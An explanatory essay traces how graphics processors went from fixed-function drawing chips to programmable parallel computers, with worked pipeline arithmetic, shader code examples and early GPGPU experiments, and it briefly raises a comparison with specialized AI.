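# How graphics processors became general-purpose parallel computers, and what that suggests about specialized AI

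## What graphics hardware was built to do

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that engineers first designed to draw three-dimensional scenes fast enough for video games. It works alongside the central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and ordinary programs. Early GPUs could only draw. By 2021, according to Dally, Keckler and Kirk's *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, GPUs powered the fastest supercomputers and were the dominant platform for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind most current AI.

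How did a chip for drawing become the main hardware of another field, and how much of that did anybody plan? The case also invites a comparison with AI systems trained for a single job, such as playing Go, since sometimes the system or the method behind it has turned out to be good for other jobs too. It is not obvious that the GPU's history applies to these systems, because people redesigned the GPU several times and a chip doesn't learn by itself. Any comparison has to start with what it takes to draw a triangle.

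### One triangle, start to finish

A game represents a wall or a face as a mesh of triangles. Each corner of a triangle, called a vertex, has a position and other attributes, such as colour. The graphics pipeline is the series of stages that turns a list of triangles into coloured pixels. Nvidia's *The Cg Tutorial*, a textbook on graphics programming, compares it to a car assembly line, where every station works on a different car at the same time.

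The pipeline begins with vertex transformation, which works out where on the screen each corner belongs. Graphics hardware stores a position as four numbers, (x, y, z, w), with w set to 1 at the start. The fourth number looks redundant, but it lets a single matrix multiplication express rotation, movement and perspective together. Suppose the camera sits at the origin, looks along the z axis and sees everything between distance 1 and distance 3. One corner of the triangle is at (1, 0.5, 2). With the perspective formula in Clark (1982), *The Geometry Engine*, the calculation is:

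```
| 1  0  0   0 |   | 1   |   | 1   |
| 0  1  0   0 | × | 0.5 | = | 0.5 |
| 0  0  2  -3 |   | 2   |   | 1   |
| 0  0  1   0 |   | 1   |   | 2   |
```

Each result is one row of the matrix multiplied, entry by entry, with the column and then summed. The third is 0×1 + 0×0.5 + 2×2 − 3×1 = 1. The four results take 16 multiplications and 12 additions. The last one, w = 2, is the distance from the camera. The hardware first clips away whatever lies outside the view, which is anything with x, y or z outside the range from −w to w. This corner is inside that range, so the hardware divides its x, y and z by w, which makes distant things look small, and gets (0.5, 0.25, 0.5). On a screen of 640 by 480 pixels, the corner is 0.5×320 + 320 = 480 across and 0.25×240 + 240 = 300 up. The remaining 0.5 is its depth, which matters later.

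Let the other two corners be at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The same matrix sends them to the screen positions (320, 240) and (320, 360).

Lighting comes next. In its simplest form, it is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) of the direction the surface faces and the direction towards the lamp. This triangle faces straight back at the camera, in direction (0, 0, −1). If the lamp is in direction (0, 0.6, −0.8), the product is 0.8, and the surface gets 80% of the lamp's light.

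Then the hardware has to find the pixels that the triangle covers, a step called rasterization. Each edge is a straight line, so an expression of the form Ax + By + C is positive on one side of it and negative on the other. For the edge from (320, 240) to (480, 300), the expression is −3x + 8y − 960. It equals 240 at the pixel (400, 300), which is inside the edge, and −160 at (400, 250), which is outside. A pixel belongs to the triangle if it is inside all three edges. Rasterization turns the three vertices into about 9,600 fragments, one for each pixel the triangle covers. A fragment is a candidate for a pixel, with its own position, depth and colour.

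Each fragment now goes through texturing. A texture is an array of values in the GPU's memory, at this date usually a picture of a surface such as brick. The hardware looks up the color at the right spot in the picture and combines it with the lighting, so that a red value of 200 under 80% light becomes 160. The depth test comes last. If the nearest thing drawn so far at that pixel has depth 0.7, the new fragment at 0.5 is in front of it and replaces it. If the stored depth is 0.3, the hardware throws the new fragment away. The remaining fragments go into the frame buffer, the memory that holds the finished picture.

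On the consumer graphics chips of the 1990s, all of this was fixed-function, meaning that users could configure the operations the designers had chosen but not reprogram them. A game could supply its own matrix, place its own lights and choose among several ways to combine textures, but it could not add a new step.

### Why the work suits a different kind of chip

Each of the 9,600 fragments can be processed without the results from its neighbours, and the same is true of the vertices. Doing the same operation on many pieces of data at once is called data parallelism, and drawing allows a great deal of it. The depth test is a partial exception, since it has to compare fragments that land on the same pixel. A chip with a hundred fragment units could finish the triangle in 96 rounds, and one with two hundred units in 48. Designers can therefore turn extra transistors into extra speed almost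 directly, with very little change to the game's code. There was also demand for this speed. According to Nvidia, a real-time 3D program can require hundreds of millions of pixel updates a second, partly because objects overlap and the hardware processes most pixels many times.

In an ordinary program, the next instruction often depends on the result of the last one, so a hundred arithmetic units would mostly sit idle. CPU designers therefore used their transistors to keep one sequence of instructions moving, adding caches, which hold recently used data close by, and machinery for deciding what to run next. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Kurt Akeley and Pat Hanrahan*, Hanrahan, a Stanford professor who had earlier worked at Pixar, estimated that CPUs could have become 75% faster every year but managed only 50%, and that GPUs came onto the market with about a twentyfold advantage. That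 seems a little hard on the CPU designers, whose chips had to run whatever software people already owned. Akeley, one of the founding team at the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, added that the gap applies only to problems that suit a GPU. Nvidia's *Introduction* to programming its current chips still explains that GPUs devote more transistors to processing data and CPUs more to caching and flow control.

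Having many arithmetic units doesn't help, though, if the chip can't keep them supplied with numbers. Hanrahan cited a figure from a Stanford colleague, Bill Dally, that a floating-point calculation (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) takes about a picojoule of energy, while executing it as an instruction on a processor takes about a nanojoule, a thousand times more. Nearly all of the extra energy goes to moving data. A program's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does for each item of data it fetches from memory, therefore matters a great deal.

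Adding two lists of n numbers takes little arithmetic for the amount of data moved. The chip does n additions but must read 2n numbers and write n, so it does a third of a calculation per number moved, however long the lists are. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes much more arithmetic per number. The result has n² entries, each a sum of n products, so the chip does n³ multiply-adds, but the inputs and result together contain only 3n² numbers. Each input number is used in n different products, so the chip can in principle fetch it once and use it n times. With n = 1,000, the chip does a billion multiply-adds on three million numbers. Real chips reuse each number less because they cannot hold whole matrices next to the arithmetic units. They work through the matrices in blocks, and with blocks of b×b numbers they can use each number about b times per fetch. Even so, few common calculations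 make such good use of a chip with many arithmetic units.

Transforming vertices amounts to multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a very wide matrix whose columns are the vertices. The 4×4 matrix stays on the chip, and each vertex requires reading four numbers, performing 16 multiply-adds, and writing four numbers, which is only two multiply-adds per number moved. Neural networks also spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but theirs are hundreds or thousands of entries across. Nobody designed graphics chips for neural networks, but this shared operation is a large part of why the chips turned out to suit them.

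In the oldest pipelines, each stage did a little work and passed its results to the next, which kept communication overhead low but left no way to fetch data from elsewhere. A texture lookup, by contrast, can read from almost any address in memory. Akeley called texture mapping "this awful sort of incoherent thing" for that reason, but he also thought graphics systems would have been worthless for general computing without it. To put textures such as brick on the walls in games, engineers had to build hardware that could collect scattered data quickly.

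### Programmable, but by whom?

The hardware for this existed for almost two decades before it reached game players. In 1982, James Clark, a Stanford engineer who founded Silicon Graphics, described the Geometry Engine, a chip for arithmetic on four-component vectors. A full system had twelve identical copies in a row. Four did the matrix multiplication, six clipped shapes to the visible volume (one chip for each side), and two scaled the result to the screen. A code loaded at power-on set each chip's job. Together they performed about 5 million floating-point operations a second, or one finished point every 15 microseconds.

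Clark described the system as a slave processor. It could not fetch its own instructions, so another processor had to supply every command and number. He also thought it quite likely that all twelve engines would fit on one chip within five years. Lindholm (2026) recalls in *Programmable Graphics Pipelines* that Silicon Graphics instead replaced the engines in 1987 with five off-the-shelf Weitek processors, because matching the new machine's speed with the original chips would have taken dozens of them.

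Those later machines had programmable processors inside, but as Akeley put it, they were "not programmable by you," only by him. Silicon Graphics bought whichever processor offered the best arithmetic for the money that year, and the next generation would use a different one, so any code a customer wrote would soon stop working. Erik Lindholm, who wrote code for several of these machines before moving to Nvidia, says the company did once let an important customer program the geometry processors. Nobody maintained the code, it stopped working, and the company gave up on the idea. Business reasons kept these machines closed at least as much as engineering ones did, so people outside the company could generally use them only for graphics, even though they had most of the hardware needed for general work.

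A group at the University of North Carolina worked on the other end of the pipeline. *Pixel-Planes* (Poulton, Fuchs and colleagues, 1985) describes a frame buffer with a tiny processor at every pixel, little more than a one-bit adder and a few dozen bits of memory. A tree of simple circuits computed Ax + By + C for all the pixels simultaneously, so the machine could test an edge of a triangle against the entire screen at once. The designers had not tied the hardware to particular drawing algorithms, and they wrote that they were "continually surprised" by how many algorithms people could express in this form. They judged the design "much more powerful and more general than we had first imagined".

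The surprises they report were mostly about graphics, such as shadows, shading and smoother edges, so they are limited evidence of an early general-purpose GPU. The working prototype could redraw an image of six polygons only two or three times a second, because slow software was standing in for part of the hardware. The modest lesson is that a simple operation applied to many data items at once can have more uses than its designers had in mind. Two decades later, Hanrahan said much the same about GPU architects, then partly retracted it, saying, "I mean, they knew they were general".

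### The GeForce 256

Nvidia (1999) announced the GeForce 256 on 31 August of that year as "the world's first graphics processing unit". Until then, a PC's main processor had shared the work of producing 3D graphics (CNNfn, *nVidia readies for battle*, 1999). It did the vertex transformation and lighting, which the new chip took over. The GeForce 256 handled 15 million polygons a second, and its four pixel pipelines, running at 120 MHz, produced 480 million pixels a second. Nvidia said the chip had nearly 23 million transistors, more than twice as many as Intel's Pentium III, although Peddie's *Famous Graphics Chips* (2021) gives 17 million.

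It was Nvidia that called the GeForce 256 the first GPU. The company defined a GPU as a single chip that does transformation, lighting, triangle setup and rendering and processes at least 10 million polygons a second, a standard the GeForce 256 comfortably met. Under looser definitions, there are older candidates. Peddie (2018), in *Is it Time to Rename the GPU?*, points out that Sony used the term in 1994 for the graphics chip in the first PlayStation. The British firm 3Dlabs had a programmable transformation and lighting engine in 1997, on a separate chip for professional workstations. Nvidia's own textbook also contradicts the claim, since it lists the GeForce 256 as a second-generation GPU. The GeForce 256 was new because it put the whole pipeline on one chip at a price that game players would pay.

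A device can be "general" in at least three senses. It is general in principle if it can run many kinds of program, general in efficiency if it runs them well, and general in use if people actually rely on it for them. Much of the confusion about GPUs, and I suspect about AI, comes from mixing up these senses. A device can easily be general in one sense but not another. A CPU of the mid-1990s was general in principle because it could run any drawing algorithm a programmer wrote, but it was too slow to produce convincing 3D scenes, so it was not general in efficiency for that job.

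The GeForce 256 was not general in any of the three senses. Nvidia advertised 50 billion floating-point operations a second, ten thousand times the figure for Clark's twelve engines, and compared this to a Cray T3D supercomputer with 256 processors. But scientists could write programs for the Cray, whereas the GeForce's arithmetic was, in the press release's words, "dedicated to 3D". The GeForce could not run general programs, so there was no way to judge how well it ran them, and people bought it for games and other graphics.

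Lindholm designed the transformation and lighting unit, and by his account he had little room to make it programmable. He and one colleague had six months. Two people could not design a fully programmable core in that time, and no core on the market was both small and fast enough. He first planned a compromise in which Nvidia's software would load a short piece of optimized code into the chip for whatever combination of lights and effects the game had selected. Curtis Priem, the chief technology officer, forbade it because he wanted old software to keep working on new chips without those chips having to run old code.

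So Lindholm put the code into the hardware. He wrote a template of about 150 steps, which included every step any combination might need. About 60 bits of settings determined which steps applied, and the circuit executed only those, without losing time on the rest. The unit took up about 6% of the chip. By Lindholm's account, it was faster than the geometry board of Silicon Graphics' 1996 flagship at a thousandth of the cost. He also described it as "as far away as one can imagine from a programmable unit". Changing any function required manufacturing a new version of the chip. His next assignment was to let other people program the unit.

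## GeForce 3 and the first user-written graphics programs

The GeForce 3, released in February 2001, could run short programs that game developers wrote. The GPU runs such a program, called a shader, separately for every vertex or pixel. Lindholm made the part that runs vertex shaders by reworking the GeForce 256's transformation and lighting unit. *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine* (Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton, 2001) describes the result as efficient, with a straightforward programming model.

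One of Lindholm's reasons for the change was the number of modes in the old unit. Its 60 or so bits of settings could combine in 2^60 ways, about a billion billion. Most of those combinations were useless, but every new effect meant more bits, more circuitry and more cases to test. Adding specialized tweaks had become "a pain for me", Lindholm later said. Game developers were unhappy too, because they feared that no game would stand out if all of them used the same built-in lighting. Lindholm also recalls that planned effects in the pixel stage needed more flexible data from the vertices. These reasons all concern graphics, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone wanted to use the vertex engine for other work.

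### Seventeen instructions

Lindholm started from the template of about 150 steps that he had put into the GeForce 256, so the designers could check which operations vertex processing used. According to *Case Study* (2010), a set of lecture notes from Louisiana State University, moves, multiplications, additions and combined multiply-adds accounted for about 50% of the older code's work, and dot products for about 40%.

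The new engine did any of these on four numbers at once. It had 17 instructions. The less common ones were reciprocals and reciprocal square roots, minimum and maximum, two comparisons, rough exponentials and logarithms, and a way to load an index. Only two instructions were purely for graphics, one for lighting coefficients and one for how light fades with distance. The designers had measured a graphics workload, and because most of it was ordinary linear algebra, they ended up with something close to a small vector processor. John Carmack, the game programmer, wrote that month that the vertex instructions were what SSE, Intel's vector instructions for CPUs, "should have been".

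A sample program in Lindholm's talk blends two versions of a shape, as a game might do to move a face from one expression to another. These lines blend the position and start to transform it:

```
MOV R5, v[2]
ADD R6, v[0], -R5
MAD R6, v[15].x, R6, R5
DP4 o[HPOS].x, R6, c[4]
```

The v registers hold the attributes of the vertex, the c registers hold constants, the R registers hold temporary results, and the o registers hold the output. Suppose the vertex has the position (1, 0.5, 2, 1) in one expression, stored in v[0], and (1, 1.5, 2, 1) in the other, stored in v[2]. The blending weight in v[15].x is 0.5. The first line copies the second position into R5. The next subtracts it from the first position, which gives (0, −1, 0, 0). MAD multiplies that difference by 0.5 and adds R5, so R6 becomes (1, 1, 2, 1), halfway between the two expressions. DP4 then takes the dot product of R6 with the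 first row of the matrix to get the x of the output, and three more DP4 instructions use the other rows to get y, z and w. With the matrix that transformed the single triangle earlier, the result is (1, 1, 1, 2). A game on the GeForce 256 could also supply its own matrix, but it could not add its own instructions, like the first three here, to run before the matrix was applied.

### What a vertex program could not do

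A program took in one vertex and put out one vertex. It could not read neighbouring vertices or pass a result to the next one. Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton imposed these limits because they kept the vertices independent, so the hardware could work on several at once.

That was useful even though the GeForce 3 had only one vertex unit, since each instruction takes several clock cycles to finish. If the engine handled a single vertex at a time, a multiplication that needed the sum from the previous line would have to wait for it. The LSU notes show the alternative with five vertices in rotation. The engine starts the addition for each of the five in turn, and by the time it gets back to the first vertex, the sum is ready. (Five is only an illustration, as the depth of the real pipeline is unknown.)

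The rotation is also why there were only 12 temporary registers. Every vertex in progress needed its own set, so with five vertices the chip had to hold 60 registers of four numbers each. The vertices shared the 96 constants, because matrices and light settings stayed the same from one vertex to the next. Each matrix took up four constants, so a game could load at most 24 matrices. The engine had no connection to memory, and its instruction store held only 128 instructions. The designers could keep both the store and the engine small because vertex programs were short.

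They also simplified the arithmetic. It used the standard 32-bit number format but did not follow the standard's rules on rounding and errors, and zero times anything was zero, even when the other value was not a valid number. According to the LSU notes, strict arithmetic would have added cost and no value, "at least before GPGPU applications", meaning non-graphics work on GPUs.

Programs could not branch either. Every vertex went through the same instructions in the same number of cycles, which kept the rotation regular and saved the circuits that handle jumps. A programmer who wanted an if/else had to compute both results and select one by arithmetic. The instruction SGE ("set on greater or equal") writes 1 if its first input is at least as large as its second, and otherwise 0. Say R0.x holds the dot product of the surface and lamp directions, c[0].x holds zero, R4 holds the colour of a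 lit surface and R3 the colour of one in shadow:

```
SGE R1.x, R0.x, c[0].x
ADD R2, R4, -R3
MAD R2, R1.x, R2, R3
```

If the surface's red value is 0.9 when lit and 0.2 in shadow, the ADD gives the difference, 0.7. When the surface faces the lamp, R1.x is 1 and the MAD gives 0.2 + 1×0.7 = 0.9. When it faces away, R1.x is 0 and the MAD gives 0.2. The same ADD and MAD blended the two expressions, but here the weight can only be 0 or 1.

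This trick could add many instructions. In an example from the LSU notes, light should disappear if the lamp and the viewer are on opposite sides of a surface. Nvidia's compiler turned the one line of high-level code for this into 13 of the program's 35 instructions. The engine ran at 200 MHz and executed one instruction per cycle, so it could run this program on at most 5.7 million vertices a second. A program that only multiplies by the matrix needs four instructions and could process up to 50 million.

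The huge number of modes remained, but game studios had to handle it instead of Nvidia's chip. Mitchell (2002), writing for Nvidia's rival ATI in *RADEON™ 9700 Shading*, explained that developers now had to assemble large numbers of shaders from pieces of code to cover every combination of lights and effects. ATI addressed this by letting a vertex program loop and branch according to constants that the game set before drawing, so that one larger program could replace many small ones.

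### Hidden and exposed programmability

Akeley disputed the idea that programmability was new, saying in the ACM Queue interview that it was "definitely oversimplifying" to think people had suddenly become aware of it around 2000. He compared the closed Silicon Graphics machines to the mobile phones of 2008, which seemed unprogrammable because only a small group of people could extend them.

Rost (2002), in *The OpenGL Shading Language*, supports him from the experience of another company, 3Dlabs. Graphics hardware could take two years or more to design, and the software standards it had to support would change in that time. Manufacturers built in some programmability just to be up to date at release. They hid the programmability for much the same reasons as Silicon Graphics did, and also because training and supporting customers was expensive. Lindholm adds a technical obstacle. A programmable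 pipeline needs more than one programmable unit and a way to pass data between them, but only the geometry processor was programmable in the Silicon Graphics machines.

Akeley's smooth trend fits workstations better than PCs. Before the GeForce 256, a PC's CPU transformed the vertices, and any game programmer could change how it did so. Moving this work to the GeForce 256 made it faster, but programmers could no longer change how it was done. The GeForce 3 restored part of that control.

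The change by 2001 was largely in the interface. Microsoft wrote the vertex instructions into DirectX 8, the Windows software through which games control graphics hardware, so developers could write for one standard that several manufacturers would support. Carmack thought Microsoft was doing everyone a favour by forcing a single interface on them. According to the LSU notes, Nvidia's software translated these instructions into an undocumented internal set. Nvidia could therefore redesign the hardware without breaking the games, something Silicon Graphics had not managed with its customers' code.

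Film studios had long wanted programmable shading, and Tom Duff of Pixar, who interviewed Akeley and Hanrahan, liked to think that pressure from film-makers had brought it about. Hanrahan replied that hardware companies always knew Duff was right to want it but could not justify the cost. Then games became so sophisticated that they could not look any better unless people like Carmack wrote their own effects, and the games market was large enough to fund the work. Akeley thought a few big mistakes could have ended the development. He noted that custom hardware in many other markets never evolved this way, and he attributed the difference mainly to market opportunity.

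These are insiders' recollections, and Akeley admits he was among those who resisted opening up the hardware. But they match Lindholm's account of developers who wanted their own look. They also suggest that the technology alone would not have been enough, because similar programmable hardware had existed for years without customers who could pay to have it opened.

Another, more physical reason was memory traffic. Before shaders, developers could get custom effects out of fixed hardware by drawing the scene many times, performing one simple operation in each pass and storing the intermediate results in the frame buffer. Almost any computation can be broken up this way, according to a paper reprinted by Kilgard in *Cg*. But ten operations in ten passes require ten reads and ten writes for each pixel. A program that does all ten while the pixel is on the chip needs one read and one write,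 so its arithmetic intensity is ten times higher. Arithmetic speed was growing faster than memory bandwidth, so the multipass method fell further behind with each generation.

### Pixel programs and floating point

The GeForce 3 had programmable vertex processing but only what Lindholm calls "rudimentary" pixel shaders, whose most popular use was reflections in water. ATI's Radeon 9700 made the larger advance in 2002. Its pixel programs could contain up to 64 arithmetic and 32 texture instructions. Unlike earlier pixel shaders, they calculated in floating point.

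Games needed floating-point numbers to handle wide differences in brightness. Earlier chips stored each colour as a whole number with 256 possible values, and Shimpi (2002), in *ATI's Radeon 9700 (R300)*, explained what goes wrong when a game makes a scene 64 times brighter. A candle with brightness 5 and a lamp with brightness 100 should come to 320 and 6,400, but both get cut off at 255, so the candle ends up as bright as the lamp. Floating-point numbers have enough range to represent both values without cutting them off. Scientific programs need the same range, but games alone gave ATI sufficient reason to add it.

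The Radeon 9700 also dropped the fixed-function vertex hardware, and its programmable vertex unit was good enough to take over the work. flipCode's *ATI Mojo Day 2002* (2002), a developer's report from an ATI event, describes how ATI's software now performed the old transformation and lighting with a vertex program. The usual advice to developers had been to use the fixed functions wherever possible because dedicated circuits were faster, but on this chip a developer could probably write a more efficient program than ATI's all-purpose one.

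Software lagged behind the hardware, though. A reviewer at The Tech Report was surprised that the card came with no software that could use its floating-point features, and found none online. Microsoft had not yet released the version of DirectX that supported them. People bought the first cards as faster versions of what they already had.

Nvidia's answer, the GeForce FX, reached the market in January 2003. Nvidia's *NV_fragment_program* (2002), the specification for its pixel programs, allowed at least 1,024 instructions and a choice between 32-bit and 16-bit floating point. The 16-bit format was generally adequate for colours and could be faster. The specification also stated that the inputs called "texture coordinates" did not have to relate to textures. Nvidia's *NV_fragment_program2* later added loops, subroutines and branches that depended on a pixel's own data.

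### Reading from computed addresses

Akeley attributed much of the chip's growing generality to texture mapping and its ability to fetch values from elsewhere in memory, an operation known as a gather. Neighbouring pixels fetch neighbouring values when a texture is simply laid over a wall, but they can fetch from anywhere once a shader can calculate the address itself.

Mitchell's example of a shader that draws wood makes good use of this. Tree rings depend on the distance from the centre of the trunk, so the program works out that distance for each pixel and looks up the answer in a table:

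```
dp2add r0, t0, t0, c1.w
rsq r0, r0.x
rcp r0, r0.x
mul r0, r0, c2.w
texld r0, r0, s1
```

For a pixel at x = 3, y = 4 in the trunk's coordinates, the first instruction computes x² + y² = 25. The next two take the reciprocal square root, 0.2, and its reciprocal, 5, which is the distance. The fourth multiplies the distance by a ring frequency, say 0.1, to get 0.5. The last instruction reads the texture at position 0.5, halfway along. The texture holds the values of a function that rises and falls with each ring, rather than a picture of wood, and the program uses the result to mix a light and a dark brown. Mitchell got the irregularities from another texture, filled with random-looking numbers, because the chip had no hardware to generate such noise.

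The GeForce FX went further, since a program could use the value from one read to calculate the address of the next, more than a thousand times in a row. Ordinary programs follow lists and trees in the same way. Akeley's argument needs a qualification here, because texture hardware had fetched scattered data for years without making the chips general. The chips gained something like a computer's access to memory only when programs could choose the addresses.

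Reading from memory takes far longer than an addition. CPU designers shorten the wait with large caches. GPUs have texture caches as well, which Akeley considered much cheaper than a CPU's, but they mostly switch to other work during the wait. If a read takes 200 cycles and a shader does 10 cycles of arithmetic for each read, the chip can stay busy by switching among about 20 other groups of pixels while the first group waits. This doesn't finish any single pixel sooner, but it finishes the picture sooner because the arithmetic units hardly ever stop. The GeForce 3 switched among vertices in the same way on a much smaller scale, and both methods depend on each vertex or pixel being independent of the others.

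A contributor to the forum thread *GPU Memory Latency* calculated that one later ATI chip, the R580, could keep a nominal maximum of 24,576 pixels in progress at once. Each waiting pixel needs registers for its temporary results, and register memory is limited, so a program that uses many registers leaves room for fewer waiting pixels. Nvidia's early pixel shaders ran the new programs inefficiently because engineers had laid them over an older design, which calculated an address, started the read, sent the pixel down a long delay line and did the arithmetic at the end. Lindholm thought the whole thing "needed a rebuild".

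Pixel programs were still much more restricted in writing data than in reading it. In the version of the OpenGL graphics standard that Rost described, a pixel program could read many values from many textures, but it could output results only for its own pixel and could not change that pixel's position on the screen. It also could not read the neighbouring pixels being processed.

### Languages for shaders

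Few people wanted to write instructions like these by hand, and the RenderMan shading language already offered a model for something better. Most film-rendering software used it, and it let artists and programmers describe surfaces and lights with formulas. Hanrahan had helped design the RenderMan interface at Pixar. RenderMan did not have to run in real time, because film studios could wait for each frame.

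Hanrahan also belonged to the Stanford group that brought the idea to graphics chips, with a language called RTSL. *A Real-Time Procedural Shading System for Programmable Graphics Hardware* (Proudfoot, Mark and colleagues, 2001) organized the language around how often each calculation has to run. A programmer wrote a single shader and could mark parts of it to run once per vertex or once per pixel, so the code no longer depended on the details of the two processors. RTSL was still a language for shading, and it could not easily support the branching that vertex processors gained in 2002.

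Nvidia and Microsoft took a different approach in the language that Nvidia called Cg. Bill Mark, who had worked on RTSL, designed it with Steven Glanville, Akeley and Kilgard. One of the four had earlier helped keep customers from programming the Silicon Graphics machines. They modelled Cg on C, a general-purpose language that stays close to the hardware. They replaced RenderMan's special types for colours and points, and its separate programs for surfaces and lights, with general data structures. They explicitly aimed to support uses other than shading. In August 2002, Rost also expected the new processors to handle data other than graphics commands. Lindholm's reasons for the GeForce 3 had not included such uses, but within about two years of its release, people in the industry were planning for them, at least in software.

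Programmers could write Cg programs that the hardware could not run. Kilgard warned them that a valid program might fail to compile because, for example, it was too long for the chip or read a texture from a vertex program.

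## Scientific calculation through graphics commands

By 2003, a GPU could run a long floating-point program on every pixel of an image, but only as part of drawing something. Scientists who wanted only the arithmetic had to set up their calculation as a scene to be drawn. This practice became known as GPGPU, short for general-purpose computing on GPUs. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware*, Buck (2006) wrote that expressing an algorithm in textures, triangles and pixels was hard even for the most advanced graphics developers. He thought this difficulty had held back the use of GPUs as ordinary computing devices.

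### Adding two arrays by drawing a rectangle

A small example is the calculation y = y + a·x, which multiplies every element of one array by a number a and adds it to the matching element of another. Scientific programs do this so often that the standard linear algebra library has a routine for it, called SAXPY. On a CPU it takes a short loop:

```
for (i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    y[i] = y[i] + a * x[i];
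```

Göddeke's *GPGPU::Basic Math Tutorial*, a guide from 2005 and 2006, explains how to compute y + ax on a GPU, where x and y are lists of numbers and a is a single number. If x is (10, 20, 30, 40), y is (1, 2, 3, 4) and a is 0.5, the answer is (6, 12, 18, 24).

The program first copies both arrays into the GPU's memory as textures. GPUs work best with two-dimensional textures, so the program arranges the four elements of x in a two-by-two square, with 10 and 20 in the first row and 30 and 40 in the second. Each cell holds one 32-bit floating-point number where a game would store a colour. The program also creates a third texture of the same size and has the GPU draw the result there instead of on the screen, because the ordinary frame buffer has only 8 bits for each colour component, too few to store the result accurately.

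Next comes the pixel program, which does the work inside the loop. In Cg, a condensed version of Göddeke's looks like this:

```
float axpy(float2 pos : TEXCOORD0,
           uniform samplerRECT Y,
           uniform samplerRECT X,
           uniform float a) : COLOR
{
    return f1texRECT(Y, pos) + a * f1texRECT(X, pos);
}
```

The function f1texRECT reads one number from a texture at position pos. The GPU treats the sum as the colour of a pixel because it is labelled COLOR.

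Drawing a rectangle replaces the loop by running the program once for each element. The CPU sets up a view without perspective, in which one unit of length is one pixel, and issues a command to draw a rectangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The rasterizer produces a fragment for each of the four pixels the rectangle covers. It also calculates the fragments' positions in the textures, which are (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), the centres of the four cells. At (1.5, 0.5), the pixel program reads 2 from Y and 20 from X, calculates 2 + 0.5×20 = 12 and writes 12 as a colour. The other three fragments produce 6, 18 and 24. Finally, the CPU copies the resulting image back into an ordinary array.

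Harris summed up the method in analogies for CPU programmers in a chapter of Nvidia's book *GPU Gems 2*. A texture corresponds to an array, a pixel program to the inside of a loop, and drawing to running that loop. The rasterizer, which engineers had built to fill in triangles, generates the array addresses.

The calculation needs a third texture because a program could not read and write the same texture during one drawing pass. Overwriting y would be harmless here, since each fragment uses only its own element. But if a program replaced every element with the sum of its neighbours, some fragments would read old values and others new ones, because the programmer cannot control the order in which the GPU processes them. To repeat a calculation, Göddeke swaps the two textures after each pass, so the last output becomes the next input.

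Much of the tutorial deals with chip differences unrelated to the arithmetic. Göddeke tabulated which texture types each generation of chips could read and which it could draw into, and concluded that no single version of the code would run on all the cards he covered.

### Experiments before floating-point pixels

People had started to do this before the hardware was really fit for it. Larsen and McAllister (2001), in *Fast matrix multiplies using graphics hardware*, multiplied large matrices on a cheap graphics card by drawing the steps of a simple parallel algorithm. Any matrix product is a sum of layers. The first layer multiplies the first column of the left matrix by the first row of the right one, the second layer uses the second column and row, and so on:

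```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   |  5   6 |   | 14  16 |   | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | = | 15  18 | + | 28  32 | = | 43  50 |
```

A graphics card can produce each layer by drawing one rectangle. It stretches the column across the rectangle as one texture and the row down it as another, then multiplies the two, as games do to darken a brick wall with a texture of shadows. Blending, which games use for glass and smoke, adds the new layer to those already in the frame buffer. This old multipass method from games requires no user-written program.

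However, the card stored every number in 8 bits, as a fraction between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. The product of 0.03 and 0.03 is less than half a step, so the card would round it to 0. A thousand such products should add up to 0.9, but on this card they would add up to 0, while any sum above 1 would be stored as 1. Larsen and McAllister reported a speedup but accepted that the precision limited the method's immediate use, describing it as "ready for technology on the horizon". They were counting on better number formats, which the Radeon 9700 provided the next year.

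In 2002, Thompson, Hahn and Oskin took a different approach in *Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing*. They used a GeForce4 Ti4600, then Nvidia's fastest consumer card. Its pixel stage still calculated with 10-bit numbers, so they did their calculations in vertex programs, which had floating point. Their C++ framework split a long list of numbers into groups of four and sent these to the card as vertex attributes. The programmer supplied the vertex instructions, and the framework handled most of the graphics.

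They compared the card with a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 on several small tasks. Raising each of ten million numbers to the 50th power took the CPU 4,180 milliseconds and the GPU 250, making the GPU 16.7 times faster. Calculating log(πx³) was 6.4 times faster on the GPU. Factorials of single digits were only 5 times faster, because vertex programs could not branch. The CPU could stop multiplying when it had finished with a number, but the GPU had to run enough steps for the largest digit every time.

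With ten thousand numbers, the GPU was slightly slower than the CPU on two of these three tasks, probably because setting up the graphics system took a fixed amount of time. The differences are hard to measure, since the clock had a resolution of 10 milliseconds and some runs registered as zero. Moving data also slowed the GPU. When Thompson and colleagues made a program of multiplications twelve times longer, it took only three times as long to run, so the arithmetic units must have been idle for much of the shorter run. This also explains why the GPU sped up the 50th power, with 49 instructions for each group of numbers, so much more than the logarithm, with 13.

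They then tried two larger problems. One was multiplying matrices of 1,500 by 1,500, which the GPU did 3.2 times faster than the CPU. Both programs used the textbook method, one row times one column at a time, and the CPU version was plain C++. A careful CPU program would have worked in blocks that fit into the cache, so the comparison somewhat favors the GPU.

The other problem was 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a whole list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The GPU counted how many conditions a set of values satisfied. The CPU flipped one value at random, had the GPU count again and kept the change if it helped. The CPU-only version slowed down noticeably as the number of conditions rose from 500 to 2,000, but the GPU's running time barely changed, which suggests that fixed overhead still dominated it at these sizes.

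The results also had a precision problem. The card calculated in floating point, but OpenGL, the graphics interface used in the experiments, could not send the output of a vertex program straight to memory. The numbers had to go through the rest of the pipeline and come out as pixels. Each colour component of a pixel had 8 bits and could hold only 256 different values, whereas the factorial of 9 is 362,880. The experiments measured how fast the card did the arithmetic, but many of the answers were too imprecise for a scientist to use.

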